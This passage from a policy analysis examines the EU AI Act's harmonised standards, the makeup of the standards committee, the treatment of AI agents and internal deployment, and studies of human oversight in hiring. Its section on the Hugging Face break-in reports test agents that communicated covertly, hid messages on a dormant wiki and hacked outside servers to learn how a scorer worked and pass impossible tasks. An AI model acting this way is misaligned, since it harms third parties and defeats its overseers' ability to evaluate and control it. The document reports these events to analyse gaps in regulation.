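The committee did correct one important assumption, which came from international standards rather than the Act. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally those of the organisation managing the risk. Under this definition, losing a large customer would be a risk for the hiring company, but discrimination against applicants would matter mainly if it led to fines, lawsuits or bad publicity.

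ISO and IEC's AI committee, SC 42, built its standards on this idea. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes an expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 as saying that the definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". The expert said nobody on SC 42 challenged it until JTC 21 had to consider using it to support a law.

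The Joint Research Centre objected in its 2024 brief that international AI standards tended to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. It advised drafters to use standards from EU product safety law as a reference. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 because of the same difference.

The May 2026 draft is in line with the objection. Its scope covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it states that it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". Damage to property counts only when it can affect people's health, safety or rights.

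Large technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the basis of the quality management standard, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute over this delayed work on the standard by more than a year. The committee eventually went through the international text line by line and kept what fitted the Act.

The mistake was also relatively easy to prove. The Act names the people and interests it protects, so anyone could compare the two definitions and see that they differed. Nobody can find an error in the Act itself this way. The remedy brought its own assumptions, since the draft also takes its list of foreseeable hazards from the product safety approach that replaced the international one.

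### Who sits on the committee

An assumption is more likely to survive if the people who could challenge it are absent or outnumbered. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other online sources and found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

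In March 2025, two months after the campaign group published its count, a task group within JTC 21 surveyed members and got the opposite result. The European Commission told the ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in the survey results. But in January 2025 the Commission had acknowledged that industry still made up the majority.

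Neither figure is very reliable. Consultants and corporate staff probably have more reason than others to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, though the campaign group argued that its method had no particular bias. The questionnaire results are on a platform that outsiders cannot open, and consultants may have described themselves as independents. The size of the committee is also unclear. In 2025, the Commission mentioned more than 200 experts, while CEN-CENELEC reported that the committee drew on over 1,000.

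A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several of them. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that corporate interests make up 56% of the national committee in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. The unions, consumer groups and other organisations that receive EU funding to take part cannot vote.

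Few committee members do any drafting. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work in practice and at most five write the text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that drafts often begin with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can offer it as a starting point, which brings their view of what AI systems are like into the draft.

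Large companies don't do all the drafting. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, runs the working group responsible for prEN 18228, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The Commission also reasonably argues that the drafting needs people who build AI systems.

The committee's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, argues in *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025) that standards draw their legitimacy from consensus and from including everyone with a stake, but he concedes that there are limitations in practice. Two critics, Yeung and Shaw, propose that the Commission take charge of politically contested standards and issue them as common specifications, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would make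 it clearer who was responsible, though the Commission would still have to work within the Act.

### The ombudsman's decision

The committee's minutes are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it considered an objection. Even the Commission knows little about the members. The committee's document platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standards organisations and points to CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct. Under that code, participants need a person's consent to identify them as the source of information that is missing from the official minutes.

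In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, explained that she was concerned because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards, but it had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Commission argued that the ruling does not apply to drafts, because a draft has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

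Anjinho's decision in November 2026 largely favoured the Commission. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it was working to involve civil society more, and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

The European Ombudsman nevertheless asked the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, because their standards will play a key role in putting EU legislation into practice. Her request consists of encouragement and suggestions, so the Commission can decline it.

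Although a draft binds nobody, the Commission's argument about legal effect is weaker than it looks for anyone tracing an assumption. By the time a standard has legal effect, the committee has settled its wording, and the minutes may be the only record of who questioned a clause and what answer they got.

### The faster route to publication

Outsiders can normally comment during the public enquiry, and ETUC explains that they can do so without joining a national standards body. Usually, the committee then revises the draft, the national members hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC ratify the standard.

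In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure for the late AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry. If the enquiry was positive, the members could skip the formal vote, and comments would wait for the next version, which the committee would start preparing immediately after publication.

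The case for hurrying was strong. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, and the standards were meant to be ready by the end of that year. Without them, every provider would have to interpret the Act alone, which is hardest for small companies with no legal department. An imperfect standard that the committee soon revises could protect people better than no standard. CEN-CENELEC also stressed that the enquiry would stay open to everyone and called the measures exceptional and temporary.

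A valid objection may not change the text that companies follow. Outsiders are the most likely to question an assumption that the whole committee shares, but most of them first see the draft at the enquiry. Suppose a psychologist comments that a clause on human oversight relies on recruiters noticing errors that they usually miss. If the national members approve the draft anyway, the committee can publish the clause unchanged and leave the comment for later. The Commission could still refuse to cite the standard, but if it cites it, companies that follow the clause get the presumption of conformity in the meantime.

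Skipping the vote also removes a check on the committee. After a normal enquiry, national members can reject a revised draft if the committee has ignored a serious comment. On the faster route, they approve the draft before they know how the committee will respond to comments. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the new calendar still included meetings to resolve comments, under strict time limits, so the loss may be smaller in practice.

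The July 2026 amendment weakened the case for skipping the vote by delaying the first high-risk duties until December 2027. The committee now has more time to address at least the comments showing that a clause would fail to protect people even if every company followed it. Editorial complaints and requests for extra guidance could reasonably wait for the next version.

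## When rules treat AI as a product with one purpose and a release date

The AI Act takes its approach from laws on products such as lifts. The manufacturer of a lift knows what it is for. The lift can't injure passengers before someone installs it, and it remains the same lift until an engineer alters it. The approach works for an AI system if the provider can state the system's purpose in advance, the risks that matter begin when the provider sells the system or puts it into service, and the system then stays as the assessor found it until someone substantially modifies it.

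The committee carried these assumptions into its drafts. For example, CEN-CENELEC's draft risk standard, prEN 18228, has the provider decide whether a system is suitable "to be placed on the market for its intended purpose". The last column below lists what an assessor using the standards would probably look for.

| Assumption | In the AI Act | In the standards | What an assessor would look for |
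|---|---|---|---|
| The provider can state the purpose in advance | Articles 3(12) and 6, Annex III | Clauses on intended purpose and foreseeable misuse (prEN 18228) | A written purpose, a list of likely misuses and a risk analysis that matches them |
| The risks that matter begin at release | Articles 2(8) and 3(9) to 3(11) | Suitability for the market (prEN 18228) | A risk file that the provider finished before release, and a plan for collecting information afterwards |
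| The system stays the same until someone modifies it | Articles 3(23) and 43 | Monitoring after sale (EN 18286 and prEN 18228) | A list of planned changes and a record of later ones |

Defenders of the Act can fairly reply that legislators considered how AI differs from products such as lifts. The Act's broad definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy" and for systems that adapt after deployment, and the European Commission confirms in its FAQ that the definition covers agents. The definition has also influenced the standards. According to Nannini and colleagues, prEN 18228 requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when identifying its sources of risk.

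A definition determines which systems the rules cover, but the rules may still not suit them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" in its FAQ. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, was more pessimistic. Its 2025 report, which Nannini and colleagues quote, said the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

### A scheduling agent that starts ranking candidates

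Suppose the company that makes the hiring software also sells an agent that schedules interviews. Its instructions and sales material mention no other use. The agent reads the employer's applicant database, finds free times in recruiters' calendars and emails invitations. Since the intended purpose decides whether a system is high-risk, the company concludes that the agent isn't. It doesn't prepare a risk file or carry out a conformity assessment. Its main duty under the Act is to make sure applicants know they are dealing with an AI system.

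An employer then gives the agent 200 applicants and 40 interview slots, so it has to choose whom to invite. Inviting people in the order they applied is still only scheduling, but if the agent reads the CVs and invites the applicants who look strongest, it is selecting candidates, a use that Annex III treats as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent which ranks candidates, or schedules them according to their attributes, is high-risk however its provider describes it.

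Who is responsible depends on how the ranking began. If the employer told the agent to pick the best applicants, the employer has changed the system's purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25. It would then have to document and assess software it did not build. If the company hinted in its sales material that the agent could choose applicants well, an authority could argue that ranking was always part of the intended purpose.

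Article 25 applies to a person or company that changes the system's purpose, so the hardest case is one in which nobody decided to change it. For example, an employer might ask an agent to fill next week's slots, and the agent works out that it can do this by reading CVs. An authority might say that the employer changed the purpose by continuing to use the agent, but the employer may not know that the agent is ranking anyone.

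The Act does provide for unplanned uses. Providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes misuse that results from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". For example, a careful provider would foresee that an agent with too few slots and access to every CV in an applicant database might start using the CVs. If the provider's list of misuses left this out, an assessor could ask why.

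This duty fixes much of the problem for systems that are already high-risk, but it is in Article 9, which binds only providers of those systems. The company decided from its agent's stated purpose that the agent was not high-risk, so it never had to consider whether the agent might rank people. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to consider foreseeable uses when they classify an agent. This is sensible, but the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on classification emphasize the intended purpose.

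*EU AI Act* (Finn, 2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, explains that a system cannot count as high-risk if its purpose matches none of the uses in Annex III. Under the guidelines, though, a company can't escape the high-risk rules by pointing out that a recruiter makes the final decision, or by splitting the work between a scheduling agent and a separate scoring tool and claiming that neither selects candidates. Linked systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, count as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person.

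The rule on joint outputs is promising because it depends on what the systems do as well as what their providers intended. But it applies only to combinations of systems. For a single agent that drifts into ranking, the guidelines still appear to depend on what the provider intended before the sale.

### Permissions instead of purposes

The difficulty is greater for companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms, because they cannot predict what their customers will build. Nannini and colleagues say these companies can either exclude high-risk uses, both in the contract and technically, or design for the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger.

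A ban in the contract is easy to add, but on its own it may change only who gets the blame. Technical limits are more useful. The scheduling agent needs names, contact details and free times, so the company could give it access only to those. Telling the agent not to read CVs is much weaker, because a language model may not follow the instruction. Nannini and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that summarises email should have no permission to send or delete anything.

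An assessor can also test a permission directly by logging in with the agent's account and trying to open a CV. Nannini and colleagues think a provider should start with a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Such a list would make a better audit criterion than the stated purpose because it describes what the agent can do.

Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents, which found that current defences do not stop agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold. For example, the scheduling agent could still offer the most convenient times to people with certain names.

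If the agent is not high-risk, other EU laws add little protection. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the general law on product safety probably doesn't cover software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does cover it, but only for cybersecurity. As a result, no EU law requires anyone to check before sale that ordinary use of such an agent won't harm people.

### What the chapter on general-purpose models repairs

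The chapter that legislators added for general-purpose models partly solves the problem with stated purposes, because its duties do not depend on one. A provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate what the model can do, whether customers use it for recipes or for recruitment. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when officials designate it as posing systemic risk, and the code of practice covers the use of models as agents.

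This is an improvement, but it applies to the model, while many of the dangers come from what another company connects the model to. The provider of the model behind the scheduling agent must supply documentation about the model's limitations, but does not have to find out what the agent does with an applicant database.

Information about problems that appear later may not reach the right company either. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) notes that providers of models without systemic risk have no duties after release comparable to those for high-risk systems. The Act also doesn't require these providers to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on their models. Suppose a bank discovered that its agent treated applicants with foreign names differently because of a fault in the underlying model. The scheduling company might use the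 same model for years without hearing about the fault.

The chapter also keeps the assumption about release. The duties for models with systemic risk apply to providers that have placed a model on the market, but in July 2026 an unreleased model caused serious damage.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well agents running on several of its models could exploit security flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly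 to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score anyway.

The three investigators, from the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, had unusually good access. Over six days at OpenAI they obtained more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They could not read all of this themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The counts may therefore be somewhat off, but OpenAI's own account is broadly consistent with theirs.

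OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Agents were already exchanging unauthorised messages during training in May, well before the evaluation. In July they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

The damage therefore came from training and testing, which the Act mostly doesn't regulate. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded, but this test probably doesn't count as that, since OpenAI had designed it to stay inside isolated computers. Other laws, such as those against hacking, still apply.

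In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties, because the evaluation was internal and those duties apply to models on the market. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part, and the duties could cover that model if it was on the EU market at the time. Küsters also points out that companies run their most demanding capability tests before release, so the gap covers the period when they are least sure what a model will do. Aviation handles this better because independent accident investigators look into test flights as well as passenger flights.

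The Act partly covers this period. Under the code of practice, a company must assess the risks of a model with systemic risk throughout its life, including during development. This works reasonably well for a model the company later sells, because the duty extends back from the release to cover development. It is much less clear that the duty applies to a model the company never plans to sell.

### Models that never leave the company

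AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, increasingly to help build the next ones. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. If the Act's duties begin only at public release, they don't cover this period, and they never apply to a model the company doesn't release.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Act has this limit. The Act applies to providers that put a system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that this can reasonably mean internal deployment but does not recommend such a broad reading. Pistillo (2025) examines the question in much more detail in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* and leans towards the view that the Act covers most internal use.

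Pistillo's argument is fairly straightforward for AI systems. If an American developer gives its staff in Paris an internal coding agent, it has supplied a system for its own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, the argument needs another step, because the Act mentions only placing them on the market. Under the preamble, however, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and an interface to do useful work, so this would cover most internal uses. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list use in "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market.

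There are good arguments on the other side. The same passage of the preamble exempts a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and an AI company could argue that its research agents qualify.

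Pistillo reads the research exemption narrowly, because the preamble treats "product-oriented" research separately. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction, with lighter rules for small experiments under controlled conditions than for research aimed at developing a product. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, while an agent that improves the training of a company's next product would not. Pistillo admits that the boundary is unclear, especially because a discovery in basic research can end up in a product, and calls the whole question open.

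The argument from "own use" is strong for an AI company that uses a ranking agent to hire staff in Paris. It is weaker for research agents that work in California for Californian staff and may have little connection to the Union. Neither reading clearly covers the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was evaluating the model, and Pistillo accepts that testing before internal deployment is arguably outside the Act. Even if the courts decided that the Act's duties begin with internal use, the Act could still leave training and testing uncovered.

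California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from "the internal use of" their frontier models. A single similar sentence in the AI Act would end most of the argument about internal use. To cover the events of July, legislators would also have to narrow the exclusion for testing, at least for tests that can reach other people's computers.

### What the Commission has asked the companies

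The Commission has not waited for the legal question to be resolved. According to Foo (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it privately before announcing their incidents. In Anthropic's case, Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. At the end of July, Commission officials said they would see whether they needed to follow up.

In August the Commission sent its first information requests under the Act. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients.

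By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists its questions, which cover how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

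Companies with products in Europe have good reason to answer requests for information. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incomplete information as well as for breaking the main rules. Officials can therefore learn a lot about an incident that happened before release, but they first have to know that it happened, and a request doesn't oblige the company to report later incidents.

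A separate case shows how uncertain the reporting rules are. OpenAI's agents had used a dormant German wiki to exchange messages for two months, and outside researchers discovered this before the company disclosed anything. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the Commission. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that companies following the code of practice have five days to report a cybersecurity breach. They have fifteen days if an incident seriously harms people's health or rights, damages property or pollutes the environment. There is no obvious deadline for reporting agents that behave in unintended ways without causing measurable damage.

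Küsters suggests that the Commission use the code or guidance to clarify how companies should report serious incidents that occur in pre-release tests. This would be much faster than amending the Act. Guidance cannot create a duty that Article 2(8) excludes, but the code is voluntary, so companies could agree to report more than the Act requires. A company could also decline to sign the code, which weakens this approach.

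### Changes that nobody makes

A conformity assessment describes a system at one moment. Under the EU AI Act, a change after release can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and that it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission says that a system's evolution has no legal consequences in principle, although providers of high-risk systems should anticipate it in their risk management.

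This works for ordinary software updates because an engineer releases each new version on a particular day, and an assessor can compare it with the old one. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, changed software likewise counts as a new product if the update alters its functions or performance in an unforeseen way, the risk has changed or increased, and someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues argue that this test suits discrete updates but not an agent that keeps changing while it runs. If the same copy has been running all along, for instance, it is unclear when anyone has supplied the "modified" agent.

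Some changes in agents are easy to classify. If the provider tested and documented how an agent picks tools from a fixed list, a different choice of tool is normal operation. If the agent's underlying model keeps learning from customers' data and the provider did not assess this, the result may well be a substantial modification. Gradual drift is harder to classify, since an agent might store memories that slowly change its behaviour, or combine its tools in a way the provider never considered.

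Suppose the scheduling company decides to treat its agent as high-risk after all, and the assessment finds that women receive half of the early interview slots. The agent stores data on which interviews led to job offers and begins to favour similar applicants, so women's share falls by two percentage points a month. An alarm set to sound at a five-point change from the previous month would never go off, even though the share would fall to 26% after a year. An alarm set to sound at a five-point change from the original assessment would go off in the third month, when the share reached 44%.

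Nannini and colleagues recommend the second kind of comparison. They also advise providers to keep regular records of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, and to set limits beyond which they must reassess it. Without such records, a provider can't tell random variation from a real change in behaviour, so it can't determine whether a substantial modification has occurred.

They conclude from this that companies cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs, maintain accuracy and robustness, allow effective human oversight and monitor the system after sale. A provider that can't detect when its agent has left the range of behaviour covered by its assessment can't show that it meets these requirements.

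The reasoning is convincing, but the conclusion applies only to drift that a provider cannot trace. Drift in a scheduling agent is easy to trace because someone can count the invitations. But Nannini and colleagues say that nobody has published adequate methods for evaluating drift in groups of agents that do open-ended work, so the conclusion could rule out many such products in high-risk areas.

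They also describe the requirements as already binding, but the July 2026 amendment has since moved the start date for a recruitment agent to December 2027. Even then, the company will assess its own agent, so no outsider has to agree that the drift is traceable before employers start using the agent. An authority could later disagree, but it would need the records that the company should have kept.

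A cautious provider could instead design the agent so that the assumption holds. It could use a fixed version of the model, erase the agent's memory after each vacancy and repeat the assessment before adding a tool. The agent would be less useful because it could no longer learn each employer's preferences, but the assessment would still describe the system employers were using.

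## When rules rely on a human overseer

Even a system that performs as assessed will make some mistakes. Article 14 of the AI Act therefore requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. For the hiring software, this requirement protects applicants only if a trained recruiter with a suitable interface actually notices and corrects bad rankings.

Legislators knew that this might not happen. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The awareness requirement is sensible, but it also assumes that people who know about the bias can resist it.

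Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the resulting division of responsibility for automation bias as asymmetric. The company that makes the hiring software can warn recruiters about the bias, but the employer decides how many rankings each recruiter has to review in an hour.

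For remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. If each person independently catches 30% of false matches, together they catch 51%, because 49% (0.7 × 0.7) get past both. If the second person simply agrees with the first, they still catch only 30%.

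### From Article 14 to a file of documents

In January 2026, a single draft standard, prEN 18229-1, covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to Nannini and colleagues. The committee has since split up this material, and the May 2026 version of prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which DIN, the German standards body, published for comment in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework*.

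The headings in prEN 18229-3 follow Article 14 closely. Some clauses cover disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and bringing the system to a safe state. Others cover reaction times, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, which is likely to be a problem with fast-acting agents.

One clause of the standard concerns awareness of automation bias, as in the Act, but the next concerns testing for it. This could be a real improvement if the final text requires a test that measures how many errors recruiters catch under normal working conditions. Applicants would get much less protection if the provider's own staff could just try out the interface and write a report.

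Until the standard is finished, guidance from national authorities gives some idea of the evidence an assessor might accept. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from the Spanish AI regulator AESIA, lists 32 documents that providers and deployers can prepare, including interface manuals, a governance model, an explanation of how much autonomy the system has, and a description of how to interrupt it.

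The guide also recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether people notice. In one example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. This mode is very close to the test that Article 14 needs. However, the matching item in the list of documents is a manual that describes the mode. None of the 32 documents records how many errors people caught.

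The hiring company's file might therefore contain a training record for each recruiter, a description of the stop function and the job title of the person in charge of oversight. These are useful, since recruiters can't correct a ranking they have no way to reverse, but none of them shows that recruiters notice errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

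### Green's argument against oversight policies

The best-known objection to such requirements comes from Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policies that require human oversight assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. In practice, people do this poorly.
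3. A flawed algorithm therefore stays harmful after a government adds an overseer.
4. The overseer nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe, so officials can adopt a system that they should have fixed or rejected.
5. When the system harms someone, the overseer takes the blame instead of the people who built or chose it.

Green concludes that institutions should review an algorithm before anyone uses it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's data protection watchdog, largely agrees. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites Green in recommending public evaluation and approval before deployment.

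The fourth premise gets some support from EU data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer therefore has a legal reason to put a person into the process, even one who changes very little. This objection applies less to the AI Act, because under the Commission's draft guidelines a company can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding such a person. Article 14 also directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so oversight was never meant to excuse a bad system.

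The EDPS compares blaming human overseers to blaming pilots in aviation, where the label "pilot error" often hides poor training, badly designed controls or pressure from the airline. A recruiter who approved a discriminatory ranking could be blamed in the same way. If the applicant complained, the complaint might go no further than the recruiter, whose name is in the log.

The argument depends most on the second premise. If people did catch most errors, overseers would make systems safer as well as making them look safer. Several recent studies have examined how well people catch errors in recruitment.

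### Three studies of people reviewing AI advice

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. The study it announced, *No Thoughts Just AI* by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, tested what such review achieves. In the study, 528 people completed 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white men and two men from one other racial group, and the fifth was unqualified. The main decision was therefore which group would get two of the three places.

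Participants favoured neither group when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too in up to 90% of cases, whether the AI's preference matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Even participants who thought the advice was poor could be swayed by it. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand helped a little, raising selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by 13%.

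Experienced professionals did not do much better in an earlier experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some participants had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

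The researchers warned participants using the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants were about as likely to follow it as others were to follow the fair one. The professionals had somewhat favoured women without AI, but favoured men when they used the discriminatory AI. This counts against the idea that awareness is enough, although the researchers warned participants only about the AI's bias and not about their own tendency to trust it.

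But even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, these professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The professionals had full authority to override the AI and often did so, partly to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews, they asked for better guidance on when to override it and said they rarely learned whether a decision had been right.

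Oversight appears to have helped in Denmark. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could look through them or go straight to their own search of the CV database. The study compared the chances of selection for women and men in the database as a ratio, with 1 meaning equal chances.

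| How Jobindex chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no human review | 0.699 |
| Candidates whom recruiters picked from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters' own search, ignoring the AI | 0.813 |
| AI list and own search combined | 0.854 |

Review by recruiters cut the AI's shortfall from 1 by almost a third, from 0.301 to 0.209. The evidence that the combination beats recruiters working alone is weaker, because recruiters chose when to consult the AI, often according to the difficulty and industry of the job. The last two rows therefore cover different vacancies. The AI's recommendations were also slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters consulted them (0.710, against 0.699 overall). Some of the combination's 0.041 advantage may therefore come from the vacancies themselves.

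Together, the studies support the view that people often oversee AI badly but can improve its results in some conditions, which is a weaker version of Green's second premise. His argument still has considerable force, because a rule that merely requires an overseer applies equally whether or not the conditions let that person improve the results.

### What the Danish recruiters had

The clearest difference is in the information reviewers had. Jobindex's recruiters could search more than 180,000 CVs and find suitable women whom the AI had left out. Participants in the American experiment saw only five CVs. Each recommendation was defensible on its own because the favoured candidates were as good as the others. The bias was visible only across many vacancies, however carefully participants reviewed each one. An employer could catch this kind of error by giving someone the totals for each group.

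Time probably matters too. In the Danish vacancies where recruiters used the AI, the ratio was 0.734 for CVs they saw in the results, 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for the people they contacted. Recruiters' choices were more balanced when they looked more closely, though nobody randomly varied how long they spent. The EDPS cites aviation research suggesting that time pressure worsens automation bias.

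Reviewers also need authority. Jobindex's recruiters were responsible for the final list and could ignore the AI. The Joint Research Centre's experiment shows that authority alone achieves little, because people may use it to impose their own preferences. They may not use it at all if they fear their employer will object.

None of the three studies varied how often the AI was wrong, but the EDPS describes a well-documented decline in vigilance when errors are rare. This can cancel out the benefit of a better system. If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 90% of them, 5 remain. If an improved version makes only 10 errors in 1,000 cases but its reviewers become complacent and catch 30%, 7 remain.

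These comparisons are suggestive at best, since the studies involved different people and tasks. They also measured how evenly reviewers treated groups, not how many individual errors the reviewers caught, so an employer that wants to know that number has to measure it.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

Suppose the hiring software makes a yes-or-no recommendation on each of 1,000 applicants and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers who catch 30% of the errors would leave 35 uncorrected, while reviewers who catch 90% would leave 5. A checklist that records only whether a trained person reviewed each case would show the same result for both groups.

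Counting how often reviewers override the system can also fail to distinguish better reviewers from weaker ones. If the weaker reviewers reverse 30 correct recommendations in addition to the 15 wrong ones they catch, they override the system 45 times, as often as the better group.

| | Reviewers who catch 30% | Reviewers who catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews completed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recommendations overridden | 45 | 45 |
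| Errors left uncorrected | 35 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations reversed | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 65 | 5 |

With the weaker reviewers, the employer makes more wrong decisions than the 50 it would have made with no review. Agreement rates are just as hard to interpret. The EDPS mentions an audit that found police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. This may well reflect automation bias, but perfect reviewers of a system with a 5% error rate would also agree with it 95% of the time.

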